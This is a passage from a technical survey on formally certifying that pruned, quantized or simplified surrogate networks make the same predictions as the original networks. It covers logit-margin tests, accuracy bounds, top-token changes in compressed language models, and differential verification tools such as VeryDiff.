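If the true network can also be run on the sample, its agreement rate with the surrogate is worth reporting alongside coverage. Coverage cannot exceed the agreement rate, because the two networks agree on every certified input. A certified input on which they disagree would reveal a mistake in the proof or the code. If the agreement rate is 98% and coverage is 87%, a better proof could raise coverage by up to 11 percentage points, but no proof could certify the 2% of inputs on which the networks disagree. If the agreement rate were instead 88%, tightening ε could add at most 1 point, and any larger gain would require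 a better surrogate.

Accuracy is worth reporting alongside the margins but can't replace them. *HiFA4* (2026) compares a 16-bit language model with versions that compute attention in 4 bits, using only questions that all the versions answer correctly. On these questions, direct conversion to 4 bits made the margins noticeably smaller in both benchmarks, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. A surrogate converted this way would lose coverage on these questions despite answering them all correctly.

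### What certified inputs imply about accuracy

With labelled data, the certified inputs that the surrogate gets right set a lower limit on the true network's accuracy. There is an upper limit too. If the correct class is more than 2ε behind the surrogate's top class, the true network is wrong, because even the most favourable errors can't bring the correct class level. This rule works even on uncertified inputs. Together the two limits give

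(share certified with a correct answer) ≤ true accuracy ≤ (share where the correct class is at most 2ε behind the top).

In the example, suppose the surrogate is right on 1,660 of the 1,740 certified images. The true network's accuracy on the sample is then at least 83%, and at most 96% because of the 80 certified mistakes. If the correct class's logit is also more than 0.8 below the surrogate's highest logit on 40 of the uncertified images, the upper bound falls to 94%. Allowing for sampling error, the accuracy on the whole distribution is between about 81% and 95%.

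Anyone who can run the true network on the sample can measure its accuracy directly and get a narrower range. The limits are more useful when a surrogate's structure allows checking a huge set of inputs without running each one.

### Predicting coverage from margins and confidence

One can also estimate coverage before building a surrogate, from the true network's own margins. If every surrogate logit is within ε of the corresponding true logit, the two networks' largest logits differ by at most ε. Their second-largest logits also differ by at most ε, because at least two surrogate logits are no lower than the true second-largest logit minus ε, and at most one is higher than that logit plus ε. The margins therefore differ by at most 2ε, so every input with a true margin above 4ε has a surrogate margin above 2ε and passes the test.

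The test certifies at least the share of inputs with a true margin above 4ε. If 90% of inputs have a true margin above 2, any surrogate with a proved ε of 0.5 will certify at least 90%. Actual coverage is usually higher, because this minimum is for the worst case, in which the errors shrink every margin by the full 2ε. When the errors are much smaller than the bound, coverage will be close to the share of inputs with a true margin above 2ε.

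The forecast becomes less reliable the more the inputs in use differ from the inputs it was based on. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) examines how far one can shrink a small network that chooses among listed options before its decisions change. Before compression, 4% of test items from the same family as the training data had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of items from public test sets. For an ε just under 0.25, the 4ε rule would therefore certify 96% of the familiar items but only 41% of the public ones.

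Sometimes only the softmax probabilities are at hand. The top class's probability is

p = 1/(1 + Σ e^−(gᵢ − gⱼ)),

where the sum runs over every other class j. The runner-up alone contributes e^−m to the sum, where m is the margin, so p is at most 1/(1 + e^−m). Turning this around, the margin is at least log(p/(1 − p)). A surrogate confidence above 1/(1 + e^−2ε) therefore guarantees a pass. Replacing 2ε with 4ε gives the corresponding figure for the true network's confidence.

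| ε | Margin needed | Surrogate confidence that guarantees a pass | True-network confidence that guarantees a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.999999998 |

An ε of 5 clearly makes certification very difficult. The surrogate column gives the exact confidence required with two classes, but with more classes an input can pass at a much lower confidence. If a language model gives its top token a probability of 0.3 and no other token more than 0.001, the margin is at least log 300 ≈ 5.7, enough for an ε of 2.8. Confidence can therefore greatly understate coverage for large vocabularies, so the margin is the better measure whenever the logits are available.

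Multiplying all the logits of both networks by 10 multiplies ε and every margin by 10, so coverage stays the same. An ε quoted without margins therefore can't be judged as good or bad. The confidences do change, so the table applies only at the logit scale for which ε was proved.

Rescaling only the surrogate can greatly reduce the error. Any positive multiple of the surrogate makes the same predictions, so we can use the one with the smallest error. When *Sirius-Tiamat* removed the network's top eight layers, only 2.4% of decisions changed, but by a fitted line, the margins shrank to about 0.11 times their original size, minus 0.18. An item with a margin of 9 would then have a surrogate margin of about 0.8. Since the two margins differ by 8.2, ε would have to be at least 4.1, and the item would fall far short of passing the test. Multiplying the surrogate's logits by 9 would raise its margin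 to 7.3, allowing an ε as low as 0.9 for that item.

### Accuracy proofs for small transformers

Gross and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on what a proof from the weights alone can certify. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. One strategy is brute force, another (the "cubic" proof) needs compute that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and the other 100 are faster "sub-cubic" variants. All of them bound accuracy rather than agreement, but the reasoning closely resembles a pairwise margin test.

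Take a list whose largest number is t, and let Δ(s) be the logit of some wrong answer s minus the logit of t. The network is right if Δ(s) is negative for every s. The cubic proof finds an upper limit on Δ(s) as follows:

1. The last number in the list affects the logits directly, without going through attention. The proof computes this part exactly from the weights.
2. The positions of the numbers contribute a weighted average, with attention as the weights. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the proof uses the largest term.
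3. The numbers themselves also contribute through attention. Gross and colleagues prove that the worst case always occurs on a "pure" list, which contains the maximum, the last number and at most one other value.
4. The proof adds the three limits. If the total is negative for every wrong answer on all the pure lists related to a given list, the network is right on that list.

The last step is to count the lists that pass and divide by 64⁴, the total number of lists. This gives a proven lower bound on accuracy when every list is equally likely. It has no sampling error, because the count covers the whole input space. There are far fewer pure lists than lists in general (on the order of 64³ × 4, or about a million), and the proof reuses matrix products it has already computed.

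The table gives the average over the 151 networks for each main strategy. "Low-rank" strategies replace a matrix with a simpler approximation and bound the remainder. "Quadratic" strategies further reduce the work on the attention scores.

| Strategy | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (true accuracy) | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 |
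| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2^21 |
| Low-rank attention scores | 67.5% | 2^22 |
| Low-rank direct path | 63.3% | 2^21 |
| Low-rank attention scores and direct path | 61.0% | 2^21 |
| Quadratic attention scores | 31.6% | 2^21 |
| Quadratic attention scores and direct path | 28.3% | 2^21 |

The cubic proof gives an accuracy bound only 4.6 points below the true accuracy, using a tiny fraction of the compute that brute force needs. Reducing the compute further lowers the bound much more and saves much less. The low-rank and quadratic strategies give lower bounds than the plain sub-cubic one for roughly the same compute, because a vocabulary of 64 is too small for their theoretical advantage to show. Part of the loss in the sub-cubic proofs comes from lists in which the second-largest number is close to the largest, which the proofs count as errors without analysing them.

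The form of the error bound matters here as much as it did in the two-class example. With the same low-rank approximation of the direct path, the test certifies 63.3% of the 16.8 million lists when it bounds differences between logits row by row, but only 0.0003%, or about 57 lists, when it relies on singular values alone.

How well the simplified description fits also matters. The strategies that use a rank-one approximation of the attention scores work best on networks whose scores are close to rank one. In the clearest case, this closeness accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound across networks.

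The method is useful for longer lists, where brute force is infeasible. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues put at about 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes. It proves average accuracies of 94.1% for lists of 5, 91.4% for lists of 10 and 88.4% for lists of 20, while sampling puts the true accuracy between 99.5% and 99.9%. The proved accuracy falls slowly as the number of possible inputs grows rapidly. But these networks have one layer, one attention head and no MLP (the block of neurons that follows attention in an ordinary transformer), so the results give little indication of how the method would do on deeper networks.

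### Follow-ups on group operations and modular addition

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used a form of the margin test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks receive two rearrangements of five objects and must output the rearrangement that results from combining them. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Wu and colleagues use an explanation of how such a network works to build an idealized version of it, which serves as the surrogate. Their program certifies every input on which the surrogate's margin in favour of the right answer exceeds a bound on the error. The bound adds the largest error on any wrong answer to the amount by which the surrogate overstates the right answer's logit, so it is closer to the per-class form than to a single 2ε.

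The idealized network has a symmetry that makes its margin the same on every input, so one run is enough to find the margin. Checking a network took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all 100% accurate when checked by brute force. Proved accuracy averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. A constant margin probably encourages this split, since a network whose errors are similar on all inputs will pass the test on nearly all of them or none. An average can hide such a split, so it's better to report each network's coverage.

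Many of the failures arose because 45 of the networks did not fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons that the idealized version requires. The other 55 networks had an average bound of 91.7%. Wu and colleagues also built surrogates from an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, but these certified nothing because their error bounds were larger than their margins, which were above zero. All 100 networks give the correct output for every input, so all the failures come from the surrogates and the proofs.

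Modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, here after division by 59) turned out to be harder to bound. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers whose MLP layer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. They bound the error without trying every input by using the fact that the curve's slope is never more than 2, which keeps the curve close to the top of a narrow rectangle.

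For the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the proved bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency of the wave. The actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05, so the bound was 10 to 16 times too large. They attribute the difference to errors that partly cancel, with too many rectangles in one place and too few in the next, and they could not account for this cancellation without a lot of computation. A bound below 1 shows that the explanation captures something about the layer. But the error is measured relative to the size of the layer's output, not the gap between the top two answers, so the bound doesn't certify any input on its own.

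### Why a logit norm is the wrong yardstick

An earlier paper, *REx* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022), bounds the output error of a full-sized image classifier but leaves out the logit margins. It describes a quantization method that rounds the weights, then rounds the leftover error and adds it back as a correction, as many times as desired. The bound is derived from the weights alone. For VGG-16, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, rounding to 8 bits with no corrections gave a proved bound of 0.12, and the largest measured error was 0.05.

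A proved bound only 2.4 times the measured error is tight for a network of that size. Whether the error can change the prediction depends on the margin between the top two logits. Yvinec and colleagues instead compare the 0.12 with the norm of the logits, 0.3423, and infer that the error shouldn't affect the classification, "due to overconfidence". This doesn't follow, because logits with the same norm can have very different margins. If the top two logits are 0.2421 and 0.2420 and the rest are zero, the Euclidean norm is 0.3423 but the margin is 0.0001, so an error far smaller than 0.12 could change the prediction. If the top logit is 0.3423 and the rest are zero, the norm is the same, but the input passes because its margin exceeds the required 0.24. Adding 5 to every logit would make the norm much larger without changing any margin.

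The appeal to overconfidence is also hard to reconcile with the reported numbers. If no logit exceeds 0.3423 in absolute value, softmax can't give any of 1,000 classes a probability above 0.2%. The reported norm may therefore refer to rescaled or averaged logits, in which case it's unclear how it relates to the 0.12. We can't tell what share of photographs the bound would certify without knowing the margins.

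With three corrections, the proved error bound falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so a logit margin above 4 × 10⁻⁷ is enough to certify a prediction. Nearly every photograph would presumably pass. But the four 8-bit terms take up as much space as an ordinary 32-bit weight, so the surrogate is hardly simpler than the original.

### Margins and changed tokens in language models

None of the works discussed here gives a coverage figure for a surrogate of a large language model with an error bound proved from the weights alone. The certificates of *BlockCert* record errors and coverage for a stated data distribution, so they don't provide such a figure. However, one can use recent data on the size of language models' margins and on how often compression changes the top token to work out the conditions a certificate would face.

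A valid certificate cannot cover inputs where the surrogate and the original network predict different tokens. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that converting Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, changes the top token at 10.7% of positions in web text, 12.7% in Wikipedia articles and 8.3% in text from grade-school maths problems. A valid certificate for that surrogate could therefore cover at most 89.3%, 87.3% and 91.7% of positions in these texts, respectively.

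*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, puts the typical gap between the top two tokens at 1 to 3 logits in maths and code. Certifying a gap of 1 requires an ε below 0.5, and a gap of 3 requires an ε below 1.5. But the typical gap is a poor guide to the share of tokens with very small gaps, which are the first to lose certification as ε grows.

Exact ties, where the margin is zero, are the extreme case. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. In 16-bit BF16 arithmetic, between 0.15% and 6.21% of steps had an exact tie for the highest logit, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%. At that median rate, coverage could not reach 99% even with a nearly perfect surrogate. Computing the final layer in 32 bits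 removes most of these ties, but the network being certified must then compute its final layer in 32 bits too.

The errors can be very small when only the arithmetic changes. Du and colleagues compared two 16-bit formats and estimate a typical change of about 0.026 per logit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measures the effect of batch size, since a model can give slightly different logits for the same text when it processes that text alone or in a batch with others. Going from a batch of 1 to a batch of 32 changed Qwen2.5-0.5B's top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps with the smallest gaps, and no top token changed at a step with a gap above 0.05.

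The largest perturbation in that experiment was 0.086. If someone proved an error bound ε of that size, the test would require a gap above 0.172, more than three times the largest gap at which a token changed. At least 4.3% of steps would remain uncertified, over twenty times the share of steps where the token changed.

A proved bound would be looser than the largest measured error. If it were ten times looser, as in the better cases reported by Yip and colleagues, ε would be 0.86 and the test would require a gap above 1.7. That is in the middle of the range that *What Broke & Why* gives as typical, so a large share of tokens would probably fail. These figures are for a change in batch size, and 4-bit weights cause much larger errors. For a model with dozens of layers, the proved bound could also easily exceed the largest measured error by more than a factor of ten.

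Felicio's work contains another measure of how pessimistic worst-case reasoning is, based on total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities. If the top token changes, the total variation must be at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. The reasoning is the same as for the 2ε test, but with probabilities instead of logits: the top token's probability must fall and another token's must rise by enough to close the gap between them, and neither change can exceed the total variation. This bound held at all 2.76 million positions where the top token changed. Felicio uses it to derive an upper limit on the share of top tokens that change, and the compressed models reached a median of only 16% of that limit.

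Among tokens with very small margins, though, changes are common. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) studies two language models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. With 4-bit weights and activations, 47% of choices with a margin below 0.1 changed in one model and 51% in the other. Quantization is about as likely to push a near tie one way as the other, so about half of them change. The test's pessimism therefore mostly affects inputs with moderate margins, where a change is possible in principle but rarely happens.

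### From single tokens to whole outputs

Users of a language model usually care about a whole answer. If the test certifies 99% of tokens, and tokens pass or fail independently, all 100 tokens of an output pass with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To certify 90% of 100-token outputs, the test must certify about 99.9% of tokens, and to certify 99% of outputs, about 99.99%. At the 91.7% ceiling for Qwen3-32B on maths text, only about one 100-token output in 6,000 would pass.

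The assumption that tokens are certified independently is probably wrong. Without it, if 99% of tokens are certified, the share of 100-token outputs that pass could be anywhere from 0%, if every output contains exactly one uncertified token, to 99%, if the uncertified tokens all fall in the same 1% of outputs. Felicio found that disagreements between models cluster in tests of speculative decoding, where a fast model drafts tokens and a better one checks them. Calculations that assumed independence overestimated the share of accepted tokens for all 43 pairs of models. If uncertified tokens also cluster in the same outputs, more outputs will pass than the 37% expected under independence.

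Measuring coverage of whole outputs directly is safer. The surrogate generates an answer, always choosing the top token, and we record the smallest margin across all steps. If that margin is above 2ε and every step is in the domain, the true network would have generated the same answer. This works without running the true network on the text, because each certified step ensures that both networks receive the same text at the next step.

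When an output fails the test, the tokens before the first one with too small a margin are still certified. If tokens were independent and coverage were 99%, there would be an average of 99 such tokens in a long text. After that point, the true network's text may differ from the surrogate's, so a wide margin at a later step only shows what the true network would predict if it were given the surrogate's text.

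## Certifying whole regions of inputs

The 2ε test certifies one input at a time and requires running the surrogate on each. Some uses need a guarantee over infinitely many inputs, such as every image within a small change of a given photograph, or every reading a sensor could produce. Testing a sample of these inputs cannot provide that guarantee, because the networks might disagree on the untested ones. A program has to analyze the whole set instead, and researchers in neural network verification have built tools that do this for pairs of networks.

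### Two meanings of equivalence

These tools try to prove one of two properties, both of which Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*. Two networks are *ε-equivalent* on a region if their outputs differ by less than ε at every input in it. They are *Top-1 equivalent* if, at each input in the region, the same class has the largest logit in both networks. If we measure the difference in outputs by the largest difference in any single logit, ε-equivalence means that the familiar error bound holds throughout the region.

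ε-equivalence doesn't imply Top-1 equivalence. Suppose the input is a single number x between −1 and 1, the surrogate's logits are (x, 0) and the true network's are (x + 0.1, 0). No logit differs by more than 0.1, so the networks are ε-equivalent for every ε above 0.1. But when x is between −0.1 and 0, the surrogate predicts class 2 and the true network predicts class 1. The reverse implication fails too. Networks with logits (x, 0) and (100x, 0) always make the same prediction, although their first logits differ by up to 99.

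In the example with the shift of 0.1, the surrogate's margin is |x|, so the 2ε test certifies every input with |x| > 0.2, which is 80% of the interval. The networks disagree on 5% of the interval. On the remaining 15% they agree, but the test does not certify it.

### Why some inputs always fail the test

A smaller ε would raise that 80%, but never to 100%, because the margin is zero at x = 0. The same is true of any continuous surrogate that predicts two classes on a connected region, where a path joins any two points. On a path from an input where the surrogate predicts class A to one where it predicts another class, the margin must be zero somewhere.

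1. Let p be the last point on the path up to which no class has overtaken A.
2. The logits are continuous, so no class is above A at p itself.
3. Some class B is above A at points just beyond p, as close to p as one likes. By continuity again, B can't be below A at p.
4. A and B therefore tie at p, and the margin there is zero.

An input with zero margin fails the test for every positive ε. If the margin changes by at most M per unit of distance, every input within 2ε/M of that input also stays uncertified. Proving a smaller ε narrows this band of uncertified inputs but can't remove it.

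Rounding the surrogate's activations does not make it possible to certify a region on which it predicts two classes. A rounded surrogate jumps from one value to the next, so its margin may skip zero. But if its margin exceeded 2ε everywhere on the region, the true network would predict the same two classes and, being continuous, would have a tie somewhere. The surrogate's margin at that point could be at most 2ε, a contradiction, because the margins of the two networks never differ by more than 2ε.

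Two networks can still be Top-1 equivalent on such a region, as networks with logits (x, 0) and (100x, 0) are. A constant error bound ε cannot certify this equivalence, but a bound that shrinks to zero along with the margin can certify every input except the ties. Trained networks, though, are usually not equivalent on such a region. Pruning nearly always moves the boundary between classes a little, so the predictions will differ on some inputs in a large region. One can then shrink the region until it contains a single predicted class, or leave out the inputs near the boundary.

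### Bound propagation for one network and for two

Even when a region has only one predicted class, certifying it requires proving a maximum error and a minimum margin over infinitely many inputs. Bound propagation does this by computing guaranteed ranges for the activations, layer by layer. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, starts with a range for each input. For each neuron, it computes the smallest and largest possible weighted sums, applies the activation function to both, and passes the resulting range to the next layer.

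The ranges always contain the true values but may be much too wide, because interval arithmetic does not track how neurons are related. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, the method bounds their difference between −2 and 2, even though the difference is always zero. This is a serious drawback for comparing a network with a surrogate, since the two are nearly copies of each other.

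Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced a remedy in 2020 with a tool called ReluDiff. Their differential method tracks a range for the difference between the two networks at every layer, alongside the ranges for each network. If a layer has weights W in the true network and V in the surrogate, and receives activations a and b respectively, then

Wa − Vb = W(a − b) + (W − V)b.

The term W(a − b) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (W − V)b adds the difference due to this layer's weights. Both are small when the networks are similar. A ReLU cannot increase the difference, because |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| is at most |a − b|.

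In a small example, the true network computes 2 × max(0, x) and the surrogate computes 1.9 × max(0, 0.9x), with x between −1 and 1. Bounding each network separately gives a true output between 0 and 2 and a surrogate output between 0 and 1.71, so the bound on their difference runs from −1.71 to 2. The differential method instead tracks the difference through each layer. Before the ReLU the difference is 0.1x, which lies within ±0.1, and it stays within ±0.1 afterwards. The output difference is 2 times this difference plus 0.1 times the surrogate's ReLU output, so it lies in 2 × [−0.1, 0.1] + 0.1 × [0, 0.9], or between −0.2 and 0.29. The proved ε falls from 2 to 0.29, which is the true maximum error.

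*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) extended this approach to quantized networks with rounded weights and activations. Rounding an activation can change it by up to half a quantization step, so the method widens the difference range by that amount at every hidden layer. One version uses plain intervals. Another, "symbolic" version bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input, which preserves more of the relations between neurons. If neither range is tight enough, the tool describes both networks exactly in a mixed-integer program (an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) and passes it to a solver.

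The MNIST tests used 30 images of handwritten digits and let every pixel vary by up to 3 of its 256 levels. For each image, the tool tried to prove five error bounds between 1 and 8, for a total of 150 tasks per network. The table shows how many tasks each analysis proved for 8-bit networks, before any use of the mixed-integer program.

| Hidden layers | Separate ranges | Difference, intervals | Difference, symbolic |
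|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| 2 of 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

For the largest network, the average width of the error range fell from 226 with separate ranges to 6.2 with the symbolic version. Every method's bounds get looser as the network gets deeper, because each layer's overestimate feeds into the next.

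The symbolic version isn't always best. On a 4-bit version of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, separate ranges proved 15 of 25 tasks for the smallest region and the symbolic version proved none. At 8 bits, separate ranges proved none and the symbolic version proved 24. Every analysis gives valid ranges, so one can run several and keep the tightest range.

These proofs bound the error only on the predicted class's logit, so they don't certify the prediction. Another class's logit could still rise by any amount. Certifying the prediction would require bounding the error on every class's logit, or bounding the differences between logits directly.

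### How VeryDiff analyses a region

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeryDiff, a tool that can try to prove either kind of equivalence. It represents sets of activations as zonotopes, in which each neuron's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. Two neurons that both equal an input x have the same expression, so subtracting one from the other gives exactly zero. Weighted sums of neurons are also computed exactly. A neuron's maximum is its constant plus the sum of the absolute values of its weights on these variables, and its minimum is the constant minus that sum.

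A ReLU is harder to handle. If its input is always negative, the output is zero, and if the input is always positive, the output equals the input. If the input can have either sign, the ReLU is "unstable" and no single linear expression fits it. VeryDiff then approximates the ReLU with a sloping line and adds a new variable to cover the error. For u between −1 and 1, it replaces max(0, u) with u/2 + 1/4 + p/4, where p is the new variable.

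When VeryDiff does this in both networks, each gets its own new variable, and subtracting the results no longer cancels the errors. The tool therefore carries a third zonotope for the difference and updates it by the rule for Wa − Vb above. In the small example, this gives the following ranges:

| Method | Guaranteed range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals | −1.71 to 2 |
| Separate zonotopes | −1 to 1.15 |
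| Difference tracked with intervals | −0.2 to 0.29 |
| Difference tracked with zonotopes | −0.25 to 0.29 |
| Actual difference | 0 to 0.29 |

To check ε-equivalence, VeryDiff reads the range of each logit's error from the third zonotope. Top-1 equivalence depends on the order of the logits, so the tool searches for a violation with linear programs, which maximise a linear expression under linear constraints. For each pair of classes k and j, with f as the true network and g as the surrogate, it

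- maximises gⱼ − gₖ, the amount by which the surrogate prefers j to k,
- requires fₖ ≥ fₗ + t for every other class l, so that the true network predicts k with a lead of at least t (zero for plain Top-1 equivalence),
- requires f to equal g plus the difference, with all three taken from their zonotopes.

If the maximum is zero or less for every pair, the surrogate ranks no other class above the true network's prediction anywhere in the region. With ten classes, this requires solving 90 linear programs.

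A positive maximum may be a real disagreement or a result of the overestimates. VeryDiff runs both networks on the input that corresponds to the solution. If they disagree, it has found a counterexample and can stop. If they agree, it cuts the region in half along one input dimension and analyses each half. Smaller regions have narrower ranges, and some unstable ReLUs become stable, which removes their error. VeryDiff chooses the dimension to cut by estimating how strongly each one affects the outputs, both directly and through the unstable ReLUs.

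The search is not guaranteed to finish, but pieces that pass before time runs out remain certified, so an interrupted run still proves agreement on a known share of the region's volume. This share has no sampling error, but it can be very different from the share of realistic inputs covered.

### Why plain Top-1 equivalence gains nothing

Tracking the difference with a third zonotope helped VeryDiff prove ε-equivalence but not Top-1 equivalence. In tests on MNIST networks with 5% of their neurons pruned, VeryDiff proved 352 cases of ε-equivalence with the third zonotope, up from 23 without it. The number of Top-1 equivalence proofs fell slightly, from 895 to 885, because the extra computation left less time for splitting.

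Teuber and colleagues explain this as a limit on differential methods in general. Suppose the true network's lead for class k over class j is L, and the difference bound shows that j can gain at most d on k in the surrogate. The surrogate's lead is then at least L − d. Plain Top-1 equivalence has to hold wherever the true network predicts k, however small its lead, so L is only known to be at least zero. The surrogate's lead is therefore only guaranteed to be at least −d, which proves equivalence only if d is zero or less, meaning that j never gains on k in the surrogate.

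If the true network's predicted class must lead by at least t, the surrogate's lead for that class is at least t − d, where d bounds the difference between the two leads over the region. Any t above d therefore rules out a change in the predicted class. This is the margin test with a pairwise bound, applied to a region.

Teuber and colleagues express t as a confidence to make it easier to interpret. For δ of at least ½, a surrogate is *δ-Top-1 equivalent* to the true network on a region if the two agree at every input where the true network gives some class a softmax probability of at least δ. The logit of that class exceeds every other logit by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), by the same relation between confidence and margin that helps to predict coverage.

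VeryDiff can therefore run the same linear programs with t = ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is 2.2 for a confidence of 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. Any δ above ½ excludes the ties, so the zero-margin argument no longer applies, and a single certificate can cover a large region with several predicted classes.

With more than two classes, a lead of t doesn't guarantee a confidence of δ. If the leader among five classes is exactly 2.2 ahead of each of the others, its probability is only 0.69. A proof for δ = 0.9 therefore has to cover some inputs with much lower confidence. The result is still valid, but harder to obtain than the definition requires. This extra difficulty disappears as δ approaches 1 and doesn't arise with two classes.

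The definition depends on the true network's confidence, which someone running only the surrogate won't know. But the theorem holds for any two ReLU networks with the same number of layers, so one can swap their roles and prove that the true network agrees wherever the surrogate is confident. Teuber and colleagues kept the original network as the trusted reference.

### Results on digits and particle jets

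The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier that combines CROWN's linear bounds with splitting. To use α,β-CROWN on two networks, one joins them into a single larger network.

| Property and networks | α,β-CROWN | VeryDiff, difference not tracked | VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence, MNIST digits | 175 | 23 | 352 |
| δ-Top-1 equivalence, particle jets | 18 | 73 | 77 |

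The digit tests consisted of 701 queries about a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a pruned version of it. Each region allowed small changes to every pixel of an image or arbitrary changes to a few pixels. The error bound to prove was 1.0, so certifying a prediction would also require a margin above 2 throughout the region. Tracking the difference between the two networks clearly accounts for VeryDiff's lead here. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 against VeryDiff's 62.

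The particle-jet networks sort collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five types from 16 measurements. The experiments produce data too fast to store, so a filter has to decide within strict time limits what to keep, which makes small pruned networks attractive. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks with 40 to 160 hidden neurons, pruned 10% to 50% of the neurons and trained the pruned networks a little further. They tested 40 pruned networks on boxes of five sizes at eight confidence thresholds, for a total of 1,600 queries.

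The networks disagreed in 1,427 of the queries, partly because of the pruning, which cut one architecture's accuracy from 75% to about 35% when it removed 30% of the neurons. Only the remaining 173 queries might have been certifiable, and VeryDiff certified 77 of them.

VeryDiff certified over four times as many jet queries as α,β-CROWN, but a simpler version that doesn't track the difference certified nearly as many as the full method. Tracking the difference mattered more for the strength of the certificates. The seven queries that only the full method certified had confidence thresholds between 0.9 and 0.9999. The three that only the simpler version certified had a threshold of 0.9999999, which requires a lead of 16 logits and excludes most inputs of interest. For one lightly pruned network, the full method proved agreement at 0.9 confidence in 5 minutes, while the simpler version had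 certified only 19% of the region when it timed out after 10 minutes.

Tracking the difference also helped more on networks that distinguish two varieties of rice. Among those that Teuber and colleagues had pruned without retraining, it raised the number of certified queries from 200 to 236. The speed-up was greatest when the two networks' weights were close. Retraining moves the weights apart, as does pruning more neurons or layers.

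Some surrogates have a different structure from the original, so there are no matching layers to compare. NNEquiv, a 2021 tool by Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, can handle these as long as both networks use ReLUs. It divides the region into pieces on which both networks are linear and compares them piece by piece, using approximations to avoid dividing more than necessary. It proved that the outputs of two small networks stay within 0.05 of those of the larger collision-avoidance networks they were trained to imitate, and each proof took under two minutes. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and NNEquiv proved no equivalences in VeryDiff's digit tests.

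### Why the general problem is hard

Better engineering is unlikely to make these tools fast on every pair of networks. Teuber and colleagues prove in the VeryDiff paper that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks on a region with flat sides. The 2021 paper had proved the same for ε-equivalence. Once a disagreement is found, it is easy to confirm by running both networks on that input. But deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the size of the networks.

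The proof starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether any input in a region makes a network's output satisfy given conditions. Teuber and colleagues construct two networks whose top classes differ at exactly those inputs, so a fast test for Top-1 equivalence would solve the original problem. They also show that δ-Top-1 equivalence is at least as hard.

A hardness result concerns the worst case, so a particular pair of networks with similar weights may still be easy. For a method that splits the region, the difficulty depends heavily on the number of inputs. Halving every dimension once gives about 65,000 pieces with 16 inputs, but 2^784 with the 784 pixels of a digit image. This helps to explain why VeryDiff could examine wide regions for the jet networks but only small neighbourhoods of particular images for the digit networks.

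### Certified circuits

In interpretability, the surrogate is often a circuit, a subset of a network's components that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, they fix the other components at constant values, often zero, and check that the output hardly changes on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead proved this for every input in a small ball around each sample.

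Their "siamese" encoding places the full network and the circuit side by side with a shared input, so that one combined network outputs both sets of logits. They then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two sets of logits stay within a tolerance of each other throughout the ball. To find a circuit, their algorithm starts with the full network and tries removing components one by one, keeping a removal only if the verifier proves that the tolerance still holds. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a check on the sample images alone.

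The experiments used four small networks. Three classify images of digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth estimates one number for steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components are neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. Each circuit had to work for three images at once and for all small changes to them.

| Network | Tolerance | Largest change per pixel | Sample-based circuits that stay within tolerance | Components kept, sample-based | Components kept, certified |
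|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| GTSRB | 5.0 | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.92 | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

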